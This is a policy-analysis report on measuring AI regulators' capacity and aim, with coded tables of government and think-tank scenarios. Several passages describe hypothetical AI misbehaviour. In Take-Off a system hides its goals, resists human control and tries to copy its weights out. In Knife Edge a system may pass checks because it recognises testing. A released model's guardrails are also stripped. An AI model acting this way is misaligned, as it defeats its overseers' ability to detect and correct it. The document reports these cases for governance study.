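In this table, only Prabhakar and colleagues' coverage criterion records aim alone. An analyst who uses the AGILE Index, or any index with the same design, should classify points for having an AI law or AI office under the existence of rules until there is evidence of enforcement.

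The choice of index also matters, because a planner could easily get different lists of "weak" and "strong" countries from different indexes. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven AI-readiness indexes in which the average correlation was only 33 to 47 percent. According to the comparison, this is partly because national scores conceal large differences within countries, such as those between cities and the countryside.

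### Measures of capacity that planners could borrow

Fukuyama's 2013 article is a better source of capacity measures, because he tried to exclude a government's aims from them. The most common measure is taxation. A state needs capacity to collect taxes, especially on income and wealth, and the revenue pays for its other work. But tax rates also depend on what voters want. The United States collected far more during the two world wars than in peacetime, so its peacetime revenue understates its capacity. For AI scenarios, taxation is useful mainly as background evidence that a government can make companies do something they don't want to do.

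The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang proposed a second measure, the accuracy of a country's census, because registering the population is a basic task. The equivalent for an AI agency would be the completeness of its list of developers, advanced models and large data centres, since it can hardly enforce a rule on a company it doesn't know exists.

The education and professional training of staff is a third measure of capacity. Planners should judge it against the agency's assigned task, since an agency that checks labels does not lack capacity merely because it employs no hackers. This measure is not perfectly neutral because, as Fukuyama notes, professional training also teaches people to serve the public.

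He would ideally collect all of this for each agency. Three researchers have done so for more than 300 federal agencies in Brazil, some of them excellent in ways a national average would hide. A planner should likewise score the AI agency itself, along with any private bodies that do part of its work. According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013), a common criticism of the article was that it focused on governments and ignored governance by private actors. In AI, standards bodies and independent evaluators may supply much of the capacity.

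Fukuyama rejects results, such as test scores or crime rates, as a measure of state quality. He argues that two states with equal regulatory capacity can get different results if one faces a society better organised to resist. A scenario builder has to depart from him slightly, because developers' resistance does reduce a regime's capacity over them. The builder should record whether developers comply with orders.

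These measures can be used to describe both ends of a capacity axis. At the low end, an agency learns about new models from the newspapers, waits months for documents and cannot check what they contain. At the high end, it knows every major developer, employs specialists who can check a company's claims, and can stop a release even when the company fights the order in court. Either description would fit the testing agency and the labelling agency equally well.

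## How can a regime's aim be scored when people disagree about the right target?

Unlike capacity, aim has no neutral measure, because every score assumes a target and people disagree about the target. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) lists ten kinds of harm behind calls to regulate AI, including biased decisions, job losses, environmental costs, poor security and global catastrophe. It concludes that no regulation can satisfy every goal at once. So if an analyst calls a regime misaimed, its defenders can reply that its designers chose to address another harm on the list.

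### Regulation as an alignment problem

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In a well-known thought experiment, a chief executive worries that a paperclip shortage is hurting productivity and tells an extremely powerful AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system kills everyone, including the executive, to get more raw material. The executive valued productivity, but the system's objective was to maximise the number of paperclips, and its behaviour served neither the executive nor productivity.

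Guha and colleagues find the same three levels in regulation: a value such as fairness, an objective written into a rule, and the behaviour of companies that follow the rule. They call a gap between levels a regulatory mismatch, or "vertical misalignment", and a conflict between two values, such as privacy and fairness, "horizontal misalignment". Aim mostly concerns vertical misalignment, because an analyst scores aim for one danger at a time.

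An earlier policy brief by the same team, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), made the comparison and warned that hurried proposals "may distract, fail, or backfire". A rule that distracts is off target and one that backfires is counterproductive, but a rule can also fail because nobody has the capacity to enforce it.

*Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (Tlaie, 2024) applies the idea to a law by treating the EU's AI Act as if it were an advanced AI system. Two of the terms Tlaie borrows from alignment research are useful for scoring aim. Proxy gaming means doing well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while defeating the goal itself. For example, a system that identifies people in public places might meet its accuracy standard by processing only clear, well-lit images, and then work badly on a crowded street. Goal drift means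 an objective moves away from the original as circumstances change. Tlaie imagines schools adopting an AI system to give students a broad education and later reprogramming it to teach whatever employers want.

These examples are hypothetical, and they mostly show AI systems or their operators complying with a rule while missing its purpose. Tlaie suggests that the EU's own goals might drift too, but does not work through a case. The paper is therefore more useful for understanding poor measures than for understanding regulators whose goals drift.

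*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) separates the normative problem in AI alignment, specifying how AI systems should act, from the technical problem of ensuring that they comply. This resembles the division between aim and capacity. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) proposes using statutes and court decisions to teach AI systems, on the grounds that the law has dealt with closely related problems for centuries.

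The analogy with AI alignment is weakest on whose goals count. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues the broader goals of society. A regulator has no single operator, since legislators, voters and companies all want different things from it. An analyst can therefore use the analogy to describe how a regime misses a target, but not to decide what the target should be.

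### Three ways to miss

A regime may address the wrong problem. New York City requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms for bias. If the reference danger is a severe cyberattack, perfect enforcement of that law would make the city no safer from one. The law is meant to address hiring, so a scenario in which it was the only enforced AI rule would have a misaimed regime.

Sometimes the regime addresses the right problem with a poor instrument or measure. US guidance on employment discrimination treats it as a warning sign if an employer selects a protected group at less than 80 percent of the majority group's rate. If a hiring algorithm accepts half of the majority applicants, it should accept at least 40 percent of the protected group. Many companies use this threshold to check algorithms for bias, and commonly meet it by discarding data that correlates closely with characteristics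 such as race or sex. Guha and colleagues point out that the discarded data may include the best predictor of job performance, and they doubt that a less accurate algorithm is fairer.

A regime can also serve the wrong beneficiary. If only the largest AI developers can afford a licence, a licensing scheme protects them from competitors, whether or not it helps the public. Guha and colleagues think licensing is especially open to capture, and cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state requires health care licences. If a scheme that enriches large developers still prevents cyberattacks, an analyst whose reference danger is cyberattack should score it as on target and record the loss of competition separately. The scheme would be misaimed if its licensing tests kept competitors out without finding dangerous models, or if they protected banks with good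 lobbyists and left hospitals exposed.

If a regulator is working on the wrong problem, legislators can give it a new task. If it uses a poor measure, it needs a better test. If the regime serves the wrong people, it needs a change in who can influence it.

Any of the three can waste effort and also make matters worse. In several studies that Guha and colleagues cite, advisers who had to disclose their conflicts of interest to clients gave more biased advice, and the clients felt more uncomfortable turning it down.

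To tell a poor measure from weak enforcement, an analyst can suppose that every company fully complies with the regulator's rules and ask whether the danger would shrink. Some proposals, for example, would make developers register any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. If a developer hides a large training run, the problem is a lack of capacity to enforce the rule. But if a developer openly trains a smaller model with the same dangerous skills, it has complied and the danger remains, so the measure is at fault. Guha and colleagues expect such thresholds to become outdated quickly, because better algorithms let small models match the abilities of larger ones.

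The same test exposes rules that leave out a crucial detail. Differential privacy, for example, protects personal data by adding statistical noise. If a regulator requires it without specifying how much noise, a company can add almost none and still comply.

### Does "misaimed" only mean "not my priority"?

A security researcher might call a regime misaimed because it concentrates on discrimination, and a civil rights lawyer might say the same of one that concentrates on cyberattacks. A natural objection is that each has only stated a priority, not found a fault in the regime, and that the word "misaimed" makes the priority sound like a measurement.

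The objection has some force, because the verdict on a regime's aim can reverse when it is judged against a different danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes policymakers who fear that a rival country will dominate AI and so want to remove safeguards that might slow their own developers. If the danger is losing the race, a rule that delays new models can look counterproductive even if it prevents accidents.

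Yet much of Abiri's dispute with these policymakers is about whether dismantling oversight would make a country more secure. He accepts that AI development poses real challenges to national security and argues that they require stronger regulation. People who worry about the same danger can therefore disagree about a regime's aim, and evidence could settle some of their disagreement. So calling a regime "misaimed" expresses more than a priority.

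An older argument about biological weapons also depended on facts. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had given information relevant to causing a pandemic to students without scientific training. Guha and colleagues found largely similar information on Wikipedia and argued that restricting language models might be a poor match for the danger, since better oversight of laboratories could reduce it more. Their comparison used models from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current ones. If later models give attackers much more help than Wikipedia does, restrictions on models are better aimed now than they were then, even if nobody's priorities have changed. A score for aim should therefore include a date.

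### Scoring aim in four steps

Evidence cannot settle which danger to use as the reference, but an analyst can state that choice explicitly and keep it separate from the rest of the score.

1. Name the reference danger before examining the regime, and say who would suffer the harm.
2. Score how well the enforced rules cover that danger, without considering how important it is.
3. Repeat the scoring with a rival danger that other people take seriously.
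4. Report both scores, and say whether the label "misaimed" survived the change of danger.

If an analyst scores a regime's aim against the main danger named in a published scenario set, the score reflects the scenario authors' priorities instead of the analyst's. The aim therefore still needs to be scored against the rival danger too.

To score coverage, the analyst can list the main routes to the harm and estimate how far full compliance with the enforced rules would block each one. The harm's severity doesn't matter at this stage, so a regime whose rules would block every route to a nuisance gets a high score for that nuisance.

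Suppose a country's AI regulator can demand any developer's documents, run its own tests and block a release, and it uses these powers mainly against discrimination. An analyst names severe cyber misuse, the use of AI to disrupt essential services such as hospitals, as the reference danger. A civil rights lawyer proposes discrimination as the rival. They agree on three routes to each harm and decide in advance that, for either harm, the regulator is on target if it fully covers at least two routes. If it covers fewer, it is off target, or counterproductive if its rules make the danger worse overall.

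| Danger | Route to harm | What the regulator enforces | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cyber misuse | Attackers use a model through its developer's online service | Identity checks on business customers | Partial |
| Severe cyber misuse | Attackers download a model that anyone can copy | Nothing | None |
| Severe cyber misuse | Thieves steal an unreleased model | A signed declaration that nobody checks | None |
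| Discrimination | A hiring tool rejects qualified people from one group | Tests before release, repeated by the regulator | Full |
| Discrimination | A lending tool refuses reliable borrowers from one group | Tests before release, repeated by the regulator | Full |
| Discrimination | A general chatbot gives some groups worse advice | Investigation of complaints | Partial |

The analyst considers the regulator capable but misaimed because it covers severe cyber misuse poorly, while the lawyer considers it capable and well aimed because it covers discrimination well. Since the label depends on which target is chosen, the analyst should drop "misaimed" and report the regulator's high capacity and its coverage of each harm separately.

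The lawyer can accept that report without changing priorities. Someone who thinks discrimination matters far more than cyberattacks can still agree that an unchecked declaration doesn't stop thieves. The hospital group planning its cyber defences can use the report too, because its plan depends on the cyber score, not on which danger the country considers more important.

Other regimes keep the same rating when the danger changes. The labelling agency would be off target for both cyber misuse and discrimination, though not for chatbot fraud. A rating that stays the same for one rival danger may therefore change with the next. An analyst who wanted a damning result could also choose a danger that the regime obviously ignores, so it is better to let a critic choose, as the lawyer did here.

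The result also depends on how good the regulator's tests are. If the regulator checked hiring tools only against the 80 percent threshold, the analyst and the lawyer might downgrade that route to partial coverage. The regulator would then fully cover only one route to discrimination and would be off target for both dangers. It would be neglecting cyber misuse and measuring discrimination badly, two faults that need different remedies.

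### What remains a value judgement

In that last case, one lower rating changed the regulator's label from well-aimed to misaimed because the cut-off was two routes. Someone else could reasonably have set the cut-off at one. How much protection is enough is a value judgement, so the analyst should publish each route's coverage along with the label.

Defining the danger also involves values. Researchers have proved that some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. So two people who both name discrimination as the reference danger could disagree about a hiring test, for example because one wants equal selection rates and the other wants equal error rates.

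The procedure also doesn't determine which danger matters more, though some comparisons don't require an answer. Korinek and Balwit note that people who can't agree on a complete ranking of options can often agree on part of one. Suppose three regulators cost the same and differ in only one important way: the first covers discrimination, the second covers cyber misuse, and the third covers both. Anyone who cares about both dangers should prefer the third, though people may never agree on how to rank the other two. Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups generally agree on less, so a hospital group can probably settle more of these comparisons than a whole country can.

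Guarding against both dangers may also be impossible. Guha and colleagues report that US privacy law, which limits the personal data that federal agencies may collect, has made it hard for agencies to check whether they treat groups equally. In one review, 21 of 25 agencies said data problems impeded these checks. Releasing AI models for anyone to download poses a similar dilemma, because it helps outsiders find bias but also gives malicious users access. An analyst can show that a rule raises one score and lowers another, but whether to accept that trade-off is a political choice.

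Missing information is a separate problem from disagreement about values, though it can look like one. In their brief, Guha and colleagues warn that misalignment is "almost assured" when rule-makers lack good information about harms and risks. They were writing about a case where only a few private companies knew the risks their systems posed. Analysts outside those companies have the same difficulty. If they cannot tell whether a rule would block a route, they should enter "unknown" in the table, because a guess is likely to reflect their own priorities.

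## Which government and think-tank scenarios show capable but misaimed regimes?

Of twelve scenarios from the UK government and a European think tank, one clearly shows a capable but misaimed regime. In Take-Off, the most dangerous scenario in the 2026 UK set, the US government and its leading companies control who may use the best AI systems while those systems pursue hidden goals. Three other scenarios touch on the idea.

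Five of the twelve come from that 2026 set by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). Another five come from GO-Science's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials wrote in 2023 to inform an international summit on AI safety. The last two are alternative endings to Plateau, a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*.

### Coding the stories

A capable but misaimed regime is central to a scenario if the plot depends on a regime that enforces rules on leading developers but does not cover the reference danger or makes it worse. It gets a passing mention if a sentence or question raises such a regime, or if the scenario shows only the enforcement or only the poor aim. Otherwise it is absent, including when a well-aimed regime cannot enforce its rules.

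Neither UK set names a single main danger. The coding uses severe harm from AI systems that people misuse or cannot control as the reference danger. This covers three of the four risks GO-Science lists in the newer set (the fourth is human dependence on AI). Job loss is the rival danger. Each UK set has a scenario about it, and 32 members of the public who discussed the older set named mass unemployment among the main risks.

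| Story | Who enforces what on leading developers | What happens to the danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older UK set** | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Nobody, though a question to readers imagines rules for original developers only | Others adapt the models after release | Passing mention |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Nobody; companies keep tight control of their own systems | Systems behave as expected, but unemployment and poverty rise | Absent |
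| AI "Wild West" | Authorities cannot keep up with the number of systems | Fraud and espionage spread | Absent |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Agreed checks, with no enforcer named | A system passes checks that may miss the danger | Passing mention |
| AI Disappoints | Nobody | Slow progress gives safety researchers time | Absent |
| **Newer UK set** | | | |
| Slow Burn | Nobody; legal liability discourages some users | Defences mostly keep pace with attacks | Absent |
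| Open Frontier | Western rules have little effect on Chinese systems | Attackers outpace defenders | Absent |
| Augmented Growth | Allies share safety standards, but compliance is partial | Defences stop most large-scale threats | Absent |
| Transformation Economy | The US government steers the leading companies, for unstated purposes | Systems are mostly safe, but many workers lose their jobs | Absent, or passing mention if the danger is job loss |
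| Take-Off | A US partnership controls access to the leading systems | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems | Central |
| **Plateau** | | | |
| A bright winter | Nobody; countries agree on voluntary biosecurity measures | AI cannot yet design a new bioweapon | Absent |
| Decentralised mayhem | Governments ban the open release of large models after a dangerous one has spread | Attacks continue | Passing mention |

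Some of these verdicts are close. A stricter reader could remove the one central case, and a more generous reader could add a second.

### Take-Off: control over access

In Take-Off, AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading US companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the most advanced systems. The US government gets access first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the UK, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Major developers no longer publish their models' weights, the files that would let anyone run a copy.

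The partnership has a lot of capacity, since it decides who may use the technology and when, and makes the most important military procurement decisions. But it uses that capacity to stay ahead of China and keep the systems away from outsiders. During training, the leading system has picked up the goal of resisting human control, and nobody has noticed. People dismiss safety concerns because of the race and give the system control over critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy its weights to an outside server, but such incidents look isolated and the fixes appear to work.

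In its headline for the scenario, GO-Science says that misaligned systems pose severe risks. The partnership is misaimed for reducing those risks. It may even increase them, because the race it is running speeds up the spread of AI into critical systems. Whether it does depends on what would have happened without the partnership, and private companies competing on their own might have been just as reckless.

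The partnership also counts as capable but misaimed if the danger considered is job loss. Unemployment rises above recession levels, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, and nothing in the story suggests that the partnership tries to help them. The judgment changes if misuse is the only danger considered. The access rules suit that danger, since the leading systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards and closed weights limit who has access to them. Overall, the partnership is capable, well aimed at misuse by outsiders and badly aimed at loss of control.

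The partnership fits the definition of a regime to the extent that it constrains developers and users, but it also develops the systems it controls, and no independent body enforces rules on it. A reader could reasonably object that a regime has to be separate from the developers. That reader would code Take-Off's regime as absent, and then none of the twelve stories would contain a clear case of a capable but misaimed regime.

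Take-Off also shows how a single scale can make misaimed governance look weak. GO-Science scores it 1 out of 5 for both security and global cooperation. A planner who treated either score as the strength of governance would classify Take-Off as weakly governed, and might recommend giving the state more control over AI companies, even though the state in this scenario already has plenty of control and uses it for other purposes.

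### A dangerous system that passes its checks

Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a scenario in the older UK set, comes closest to showing a capable but misaimed regime. Near 2030, a large technology company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The system clears "the agreed checks and guardrails", but evaluators have little confidence that they could detect deception and cannot tell whether the system behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

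This looks like a regime that addresses the right problem with a poor measure, since the developer has complied but the danger may remain. The story doesn't show whether the regime is capable, because the Government Office for Science does not say who agreed the checks or whether a failed check would have stopped the launch. The story would be a central case if it also included a regulator that had the power to block the system and approved it.

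The older set gave Knife Edge a safety score of 4 out of 5. For the 2026 set, GO-Science merged it with Unpredictable Advanced AI to make Take-Off, and lowered the score to 1 to reflect the themes better. The new score suits a story about a system that has already escaped control, but the old one was useful because it showed a world that looks quite safe because of its test results. A misaimed testing regime would probably look like that to the people living under it.

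In the newer set, failed checks appear outside the five narratives, as an example of a shock, an unexpected event that planners can add to any scenario. GO-Science asks what would happen if checks agreed by government and leading labs failed because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses. The question is useful in a workshop, but a department that tests its plans only against the five narratives will not consider it.

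Rules might also be misaimed in Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario from the Government Office for Science. In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine several narrow AI systems into highly capable agents and release them to everyone. Most users try to limit the side effects, but criminals launch cyberattacks, and by 2030 the intelligence services learn that terrorist groups are using the agents to develop bioweapons. The Office asks whether standards or safety regulations aimed at the original developers would be enough, when other people will adapt the systems later.

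The story suggests that regulating the original developers would not be enough. Even if a regulator inspected every one of them and found full compliance, a terrorist group could still download a model, remove its safeguards and use it. The regulator would have high capacity over the developers it covered, but the danger would come from people the rules left out. The story only touches on this case, since nobody in it sets up such a regulator.

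### Is Slow Burn a story about too much regulation?

In Slow Burn, organisations use AI widely, but legal, social and safety constraints leave it with little access or autonomy. The economic gains are minimal. Readers could easily read this as a warning about misaimed regulation, in which officials hold back a useful technology without making anyone much safer.

The narrative gives that reading little support, and no regulator appears in it. GO-Science lists the constraints in more detail as social acceptance, the reliability of the systems, legal liability, and how well organisations can adapt. Liability matters to a hospital or a bank that might have to pay for an AI system's mistake, but it is very different from an agency enforcing rules on leading developers. Populist parties campaign against AI, and public opposition deters some organisations from using it. In its economic assumptions,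 GO-Science adds that regulation has not prevented firms from adopting AI in any of the five scenarios.

Slow Burn's weak growth has other causes. AI progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data and reach the limits of their methods. A market correction in the same year cuts credit and business investment, and many start-ups collapse. Even if a government removed every legal constraint, its AI systems would still struggle with open-ended work.

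The reference danger is also fairly well contained in Slow Burn, which scores 4 out of 5 for security. Cyberattacks are common, but defenders generally keep up, partly because AI helps them find and repair software flaws. Legal caution may prevent some accidents by keeping AI systems away from sensitive tasks, but it does nothing to stop hostile states from using AI agents to argue persuasively with voters before elections, or to keep many young people from depending on AI companions for friendship and therapy.

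The one clear use of state power is trade policy. Governments increasingly use trade controls, aimed at rival countries, to limit access to critical AI inputs. GO-Science does not describe how these controls affect safety, so they are not enough to change the verdict.

To test a plan against misaimed regulation, a planner could write two versions of Slow Burn. In one, an agency stops AI agents from controlling hospital equipment until they pass a security test. In the other, the agency makes every clinic complete a long application before it can use a chatbot for appointments, and nobody checks the equipment. AI adoption would be low in both versions and growth might be equally poor, but hospitals would be much safer from cyberattack in the first.

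### Transformation Economy: safe systems and lost jobs

Transformation Economy scores 4 for security and 1 for global cooperation. AI systems generally do what their operators intend, and two US companies hold nearly all of the market. The harm is economic, as businesses automate much of the work that people can do remotely, unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits leave the UK.

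The US government in this scenario is capable. It uses a range of "policy levers" to control the direction, impact and applications of the leading AI companies, though it has not taken them over. If the regime is judged by how it handles job loss, it would be misaimed, because a government with that much influence has apparently not addressed the problem.

But GO-Science doesn't say what the levers are for. It describes them in almost the same words in Augmented Growth, where most firms use AI to increase output, many new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. The same stated powers go with opposite results for workers. GO-Science attributes the better result to shortages of computing power and to social, legal and practical reasons for keeping people involved in most tasks. A reader cannot tell whether the American regime has different aims in the two scenarios, or has the same aim and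 is irrelevant to employment in both.

Whether a regime is misaimed also depends on whose jobs are at risk. A US government that used its influence to make American companies richer would be well aimed at that goal, even as British workers lost their jobs and British profits moved overseas. The UK cannot fix this by changing the regime's mandate, because the regime does not answer to the UK.

The regime is not clearly misaimed on misuse and loss of control. Technical research has made the systems much safer, and organisations typically test them before use. Serious incidents of misuse persist, mostly because attackers can still get help from highly capable open-weight models. GO-Science notes that safety techniques remain hard to enforce globally, so this gap seems to come more from limited capacity than from poor aim.

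The combination of high security and low cooperation is slightly at odds with the evidence behind the scenario set, in which GO-Science states that no country can guarantee security alone because AI development is global. In Transformation Economy, research provides most of that security anyway. The scenario is useful to planners because it shows that a country can have safe systems without strong international governance, and that neither safe systems nor strong international governance guarantees jobs.

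The scenario's predecessor, AI Disrupts the Workforce, illustrates the problem of aim more directly. It has the highest safety score in the older set, 5 out of 5, yet unemployment and poverty rise. The Government Office for Science concludes that policymakers will have to look beyond control of AI systems and their misuse. No regime enforces the safety in this scenario, so it is not a case of capable but misaimed governance. It does illustrate how such a case could arise, since a government could build an excellent safety agency and still be unprepared for what hurts most people.

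In one example of the reverse, heavily regulated sectors such as construction lose fewer jobs to automation. Legislators presumably wrote most of the rules for other purposes, so the protection is a side effect. Firms in these sectors want the UK to relax its rules as other countries relax theirs.

### When good rules reach too few people

Governance failures elsewhere in the UK sets are mostly due to a lack of capacity. In "Open Frontier", Chinese systems are the default outside the US and Europe, and Western rules have little influence over them. Export controls limit the supply of computing power, but AI-enabled attacks still disrupt critical infrastructure. In "Wild West", criminals and hostile states use so many different AI systems that the authorities cannot monitor them all, even though the mainstream companies have built fairly effective safeguards.

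Augmented Growth has the most ambitious governance of the twelve stories. After several dangerous incidents, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes countries agree on shared safety standards for the most capable systems, and international red lines require people to stay involved in most military uses. The aim is good, but compliance with the wider international baselines is partial, and many suspect that certain nations are evading them.

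A planner can compare Augmented Growth with Open Frontier to see what happens when well-aimed rules gain or lose reach. Neither scenario includes a rule that everyone obeys but that addresses the wrong problem.

### Plateau and the ban that came late

The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios by varying whether AI research speeds itself up or progress is gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, progress is gradual and development is spread out.

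In the ending called Decentralised mayhem, the American company OmniAI releases the weights of a powerful AI agent in late 2027, with guardrails meant to stop people from retraining the model for harm. Civil society groups ask for regulation, but governments hesitate because open models help them use AI in public services while keeping sensitive data private. In December a research group breaks the guardrails, and uncensored copies spread online. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, hit shops, logistics networks and local governments.

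Governments then act on a large scale. The EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, and NATO runs a round-the-clock centre for cyber defence. The US, the EU and China ban the open publication of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The ban covers the largest models, which by mid-2026 use more than ten times that amount.

The ban is a sensible response to the next dangerous model, but it does nothing about the one already causing damage, because nobody can recall weights from the internet. The same law would have been well aimed a few months earlier, before OmniAI released its agent. The Centre for Future Generations also describes developers learning to compress advanced models into versions that run on a phone. The ban might miss some of these future dangers too, depending on the law's rules for counting the computation behind the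 small models.

The new police force and the NATO centre do address current attacks, although enforcement is inconsistent and major powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. The regime as a whole is therefore more late and patchy than misaimed, and only the ban merits a brief mention here.

The other ending, A bright winter, has far less enforcement and a much better result. The company FrontierAI trains a huge model that turns out only slightly better than the last one, investors lose interest, and society gets time to adapt. Countries have agreed on a voluntary biosecurity framework, and new international protocols make the supply chain for biological materials more secure. The feared bioweapon never appears, partly because AI cannot yet simulate the necessary viral mutations. The governance is well aimed, and the technology's limits partly make up for its weak enforcement.

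Another scenario, Big AI, may contain a stronger case. In the Centre's summary, crises over deepfakes push the US towards restricting open models. Investors also want closed systems, and a few companies gain control of the market. One ending is about what would happen if those companies became too powerful for even governments to challenge.

Restricting open models could be well aimed if the danger is deepfakes, but counterproductive if the danger is concentrated power, which the Centre also lists among its main concerns. Open models give people an alternative to the dominant companies. Whether the policy is misaimed therefore depends on how much of the concentration comes from the restrictions and how much from the investors, which the summary does not establish.

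### What the axes leave open

None of these sets has an axis for a regime's capacity or its aim. The next table compares them with the OECD's four scenarios from 2024, whose two axes both concern what a global governance system prioritises.

| Set | Axes | What the high-governance end means | Does an enforcing regime appear? | Is it misaimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, older set | Capability, access, safety, use, global cooperation | Countries share resources and align their regulations | Not clearly; one story has agreed checks | Possibly, in Knife Edge |
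| UK, newer set | Capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | Competing nations agree on shared governance standards | Yes, mainly in the United States | Yes, in Take-Off |
| Centre for Future Generations | Fast or gradual progress; centralised or decentralised development | No governance axis | Yes, late in Decentralised mayhem | Partly |
| OECD | Priority for safety and responsibility; priority for inclusion and access | Both goals have high priority | The axes do not settle this | In one corner for each danger, if the system can enforce its rules |

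In the older UK set no story comes near the high end. The highest score for global cooperation is 3 out of 5, in AI Disappoints. Its stories therefore could not show well-enforced international rules of any kind, good or bad. The newer set does reach the high end, in Augmented Growth, and there the shared standards are about safety. (The UK sets leave out new policies by the UK government, so their most powerful regimes are foreign or international.)

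Users can add governance to an axis later, but they may combine several questions on that axis. When the UK's health department adapted the newer set, it reinterpreted the security axis as whether governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness. A low score could then mean that nobody enforces the framework, that it addresses the wrong risks, or that it manages risk but constrains competitiveness too much.

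The OECD's matrix is unusual because it varies aim. One of its four corners gives high priority to inclusion and access and low priority to safety and responsibility, and the opposite corner reverses these priorities. Someone who fears a severe AI accident would call a system in the first corner misaimed, while someone who worries mainly that poorer countries will be shut out of AI would say so of a system in the second.

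The matrix lacks a separate axis for capacity. A global body whose inspectors can stop a developer from training a model could belong at the high end of the safety axis, but so could one that only holds an annual conference on safety.

The corner where both priorities are low is ambiguous in another way. It could contain a weak regime with no particular purpose, or a powerful one focused on trade or military advantage, which would be capable but misaimed for either danger. A planner would need to specify how much the regime can enforce before testing a policy against it.

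## Which catastrophic-risk scenarios show capable but misaimed regimes?

Five of the ten catastrophic-risk scenarios coded here centre on a capable regime with the wrong aim, though whether some of them count depends on which danger the analyst picks. The government and think-tank sets had one clear case in twelve scenarios.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four of the ten scenarios. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) provides two more, as alternative endings to one story. Three are entries in *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list on an online forum, and the last is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. This report includes the three forum entries because each contains a regime,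 which most entries on that list do not, so the proportion of five in ten means little.

The coding rules are the same as for the government and think-tank sets. The reference danger is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Barnett and Scher consider this the default outcome if developers soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert. The rival danger is entrenched rule, in which a government or a small group uses AI to gain power that nobody can take back.

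| Scenario | What the regime enforces | Verdict for loss of control | Verdict for entrenched rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four strategies** | | | |
| Off Switch and Halt | A worldwide stop to dangerous AI projects | Absent | Passing mention |
| US National Project | Government control of American AI development, in order to win a race | Central | Central |
| Light-Touch | Little, except perhaps security against theft | Passing mention | Absent |
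| Threat of Sabotage | No rules; rival states threaten each other's projects | Absent | Absent |
| **One story, two endings** | | | |
| Race | A committee lets a dangerous system keep running | Central | Absent |
| Slowdown | The same committee shuts the system down, then controls its successors | Absent | Central |
| **Forum list** | | | |
| Regulation | Strict rules against discrimination and job loss | Passing mention | Absent |
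| Surveillance | A ban on AGI research, with total monitoring | Absent | Central |
| US Government AI | Nationalisation of leading companies, in order to win a race | Passing mention | Central |
| **2026 plan** | | | |
| AI 2040 | A verified slowdown by the United States and China | Absent | Absent |

### Is the National Project aimed at safety or dominance?

In the US National Project, the federal government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development. It might merge the leading companies into one project or back a single developer. According to Barnett and Scher, the project's two main goals are to keep powerful AI away from adversaries, primarily China, and to advance its own AI as fast as possible. If it succeeded, the United States would have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it could shut down every competing project and perhaps force other countries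 into a US-led international order.

The regime is clearly capable, at least at home, but neither of its main goals is to keep AI under human control, and the race makes keeping control harder. It is therefore a central case of capable but misaimed governance.

Supporters of the strategy would object that dominance is a route to safety. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the United States might use its advantage to reduce the AI risks that other countries create, and that merging projects could lengthen the American lead and allow "more breathing room". This defence depends on the government using its lead to proceed cautiously. Barnett and Scher expect it to rush instead, with little time to notice problems, and they think it would take a miracle for the resulting superintelligence to share its developers' intentions. They call the strategy "extremely dangerous" and do not endorse it, but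 they discuss it because they think a US government may well pursue it.

The last of the seven listed ways the project could fail is "governance failure", which is given three examples. Somebody might use the AI to seize power, the government might refuse to use superintelligence because it fears abuses of power, or the actions needed to secure the world might be too invasive for voters to accept. The first calls for more restraint on the government, while the other two describe a government that holds back. A planner who saw only the label would not know whether to add powers or remove them.

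The same capacity could serve a different aim. Barnett and Scher suggest that if the project's leaders decided their strategy was too dangerous, they could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. A slowdown might also be simpler after the government had merged the companies, because it would have fewer developers to coordinate. Export controls, protection of model weights and intelligence about foreign AI projects would be useful for either aim.

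### More control, different risks

Barnett and Scher rate each of their scenarios for four risks, including misuse and bad lock-in. They use "misuse" to mean catastrophic harm that people cause with AI, for example through biological weapons. Bad lock-in includes a stable, worldwide authoritarian regime.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
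| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

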